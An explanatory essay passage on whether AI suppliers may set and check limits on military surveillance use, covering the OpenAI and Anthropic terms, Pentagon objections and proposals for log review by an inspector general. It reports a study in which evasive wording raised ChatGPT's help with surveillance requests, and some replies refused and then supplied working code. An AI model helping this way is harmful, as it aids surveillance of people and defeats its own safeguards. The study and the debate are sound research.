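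Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million phones. An analyst asks a model to remove duplicates, match the phones to home addresses and summarise where each owner goes in a week. A delivery company might make very similar requests about its vans. If the contract allowed any lawful use, OpenAI's staff would have no breach to report even if its software recognised the pattern.

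Anthropic's terms, by contrast, would have forbidden the project if it amounted to mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no way to find out about the project. A provider needs both a term that prohibits a use and a way to detect it.

### How ChatGPT handled requests for surveillance help

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, October 2026) gives some idea of how well a model's own safeguards recognise surveillance. The study tested the public web version of ChatGPT between March and May with 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing face recognition code. Half the requests were in plain language, and half used wording meant to get around the safeguards. The researchers read every response themselves.

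ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%). With the evasive wording, it did so for 40 of 55 (73%). Some responses began with a refusal and then supplied detailed instructions or working code. The responses that gave guidance rarely mentioned OpenAI's policies or suggested an approach that would better protect privacy.

Hussain developed the requests partly by trying them on ChatGPT, and warns that these percentages describe only this set, not how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Some of the requests also had legitimate uses, such as recognising faces across several cameras, so helping was not always a mistake. The Pentagon does not use the free public website, so its version may have quite different safeguards.

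The study still partly supports the critics' objection. More than half of the plain requests got help, even though they stated the surveillance task openly. An analyst who asks only to have duplicates removed from a table gives the safety software much less evidence of surveillance.

People can sometimes find misuse that the model misses. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media, and it linked those accounts to China. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and translate announcements of protests, which would have made their purpose much easier to recognise than the code alone. OpenAI could investigate because it held the accounts and their text. On a classified network, it could do the same only if the Pentagon let OpenAI's cleared staff see the prompts.

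### Whether a supplier may set and check terms

The first argument for the supplier is that a company can decide what it is willing to sell, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. If a supplier can set a term but is not allowed to ask whether the customer obeys it, compliance depends entirely on the customer's goodwill. The supplier may also know better than the customer where its model fails.

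The government argues that elected leaders should control military decisions because they answer to voters and courts for how the armed forces act, and the executives of an AI company do not. On this view, the Pentagon also could not run an operation if each of its many suppliers wanted to review it, and any supplier that did so would learn military secrets. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government's side in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

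The government's case is strongest against supervision during an operation, when a delay could get people killed. It is much weaker against terms both sides agreed to in advance, or questions asked afterward. It also doesn't explain why the government needed to punish Anthropic in its dealings with everyone else, when the Pentagon could have ended the contract.

The supplier's case also has limits. A company that sells to a military can't expect to be told about every mission, and Anthropic's objection to lawful surveillance is partly an objection to the law, which Congress could change. Until Congress does, a company may reasonably refuse to provide a service that it believes the law failed to anticipate.

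The two sides could have somebody who already has the right clearance do the checking. An inspector general, an official who investigates a government department from within, could examine the logs after an operation and tell Anthropic only whether anyone had broken one of the bans. Claude Gov's software already records a risk score for each prompt, so the inspector could start with those scores. Anthropic would have to trust an official who works for its customer, and the inspector would need enough independence to report a breach that the department's leaders wanted to hide.
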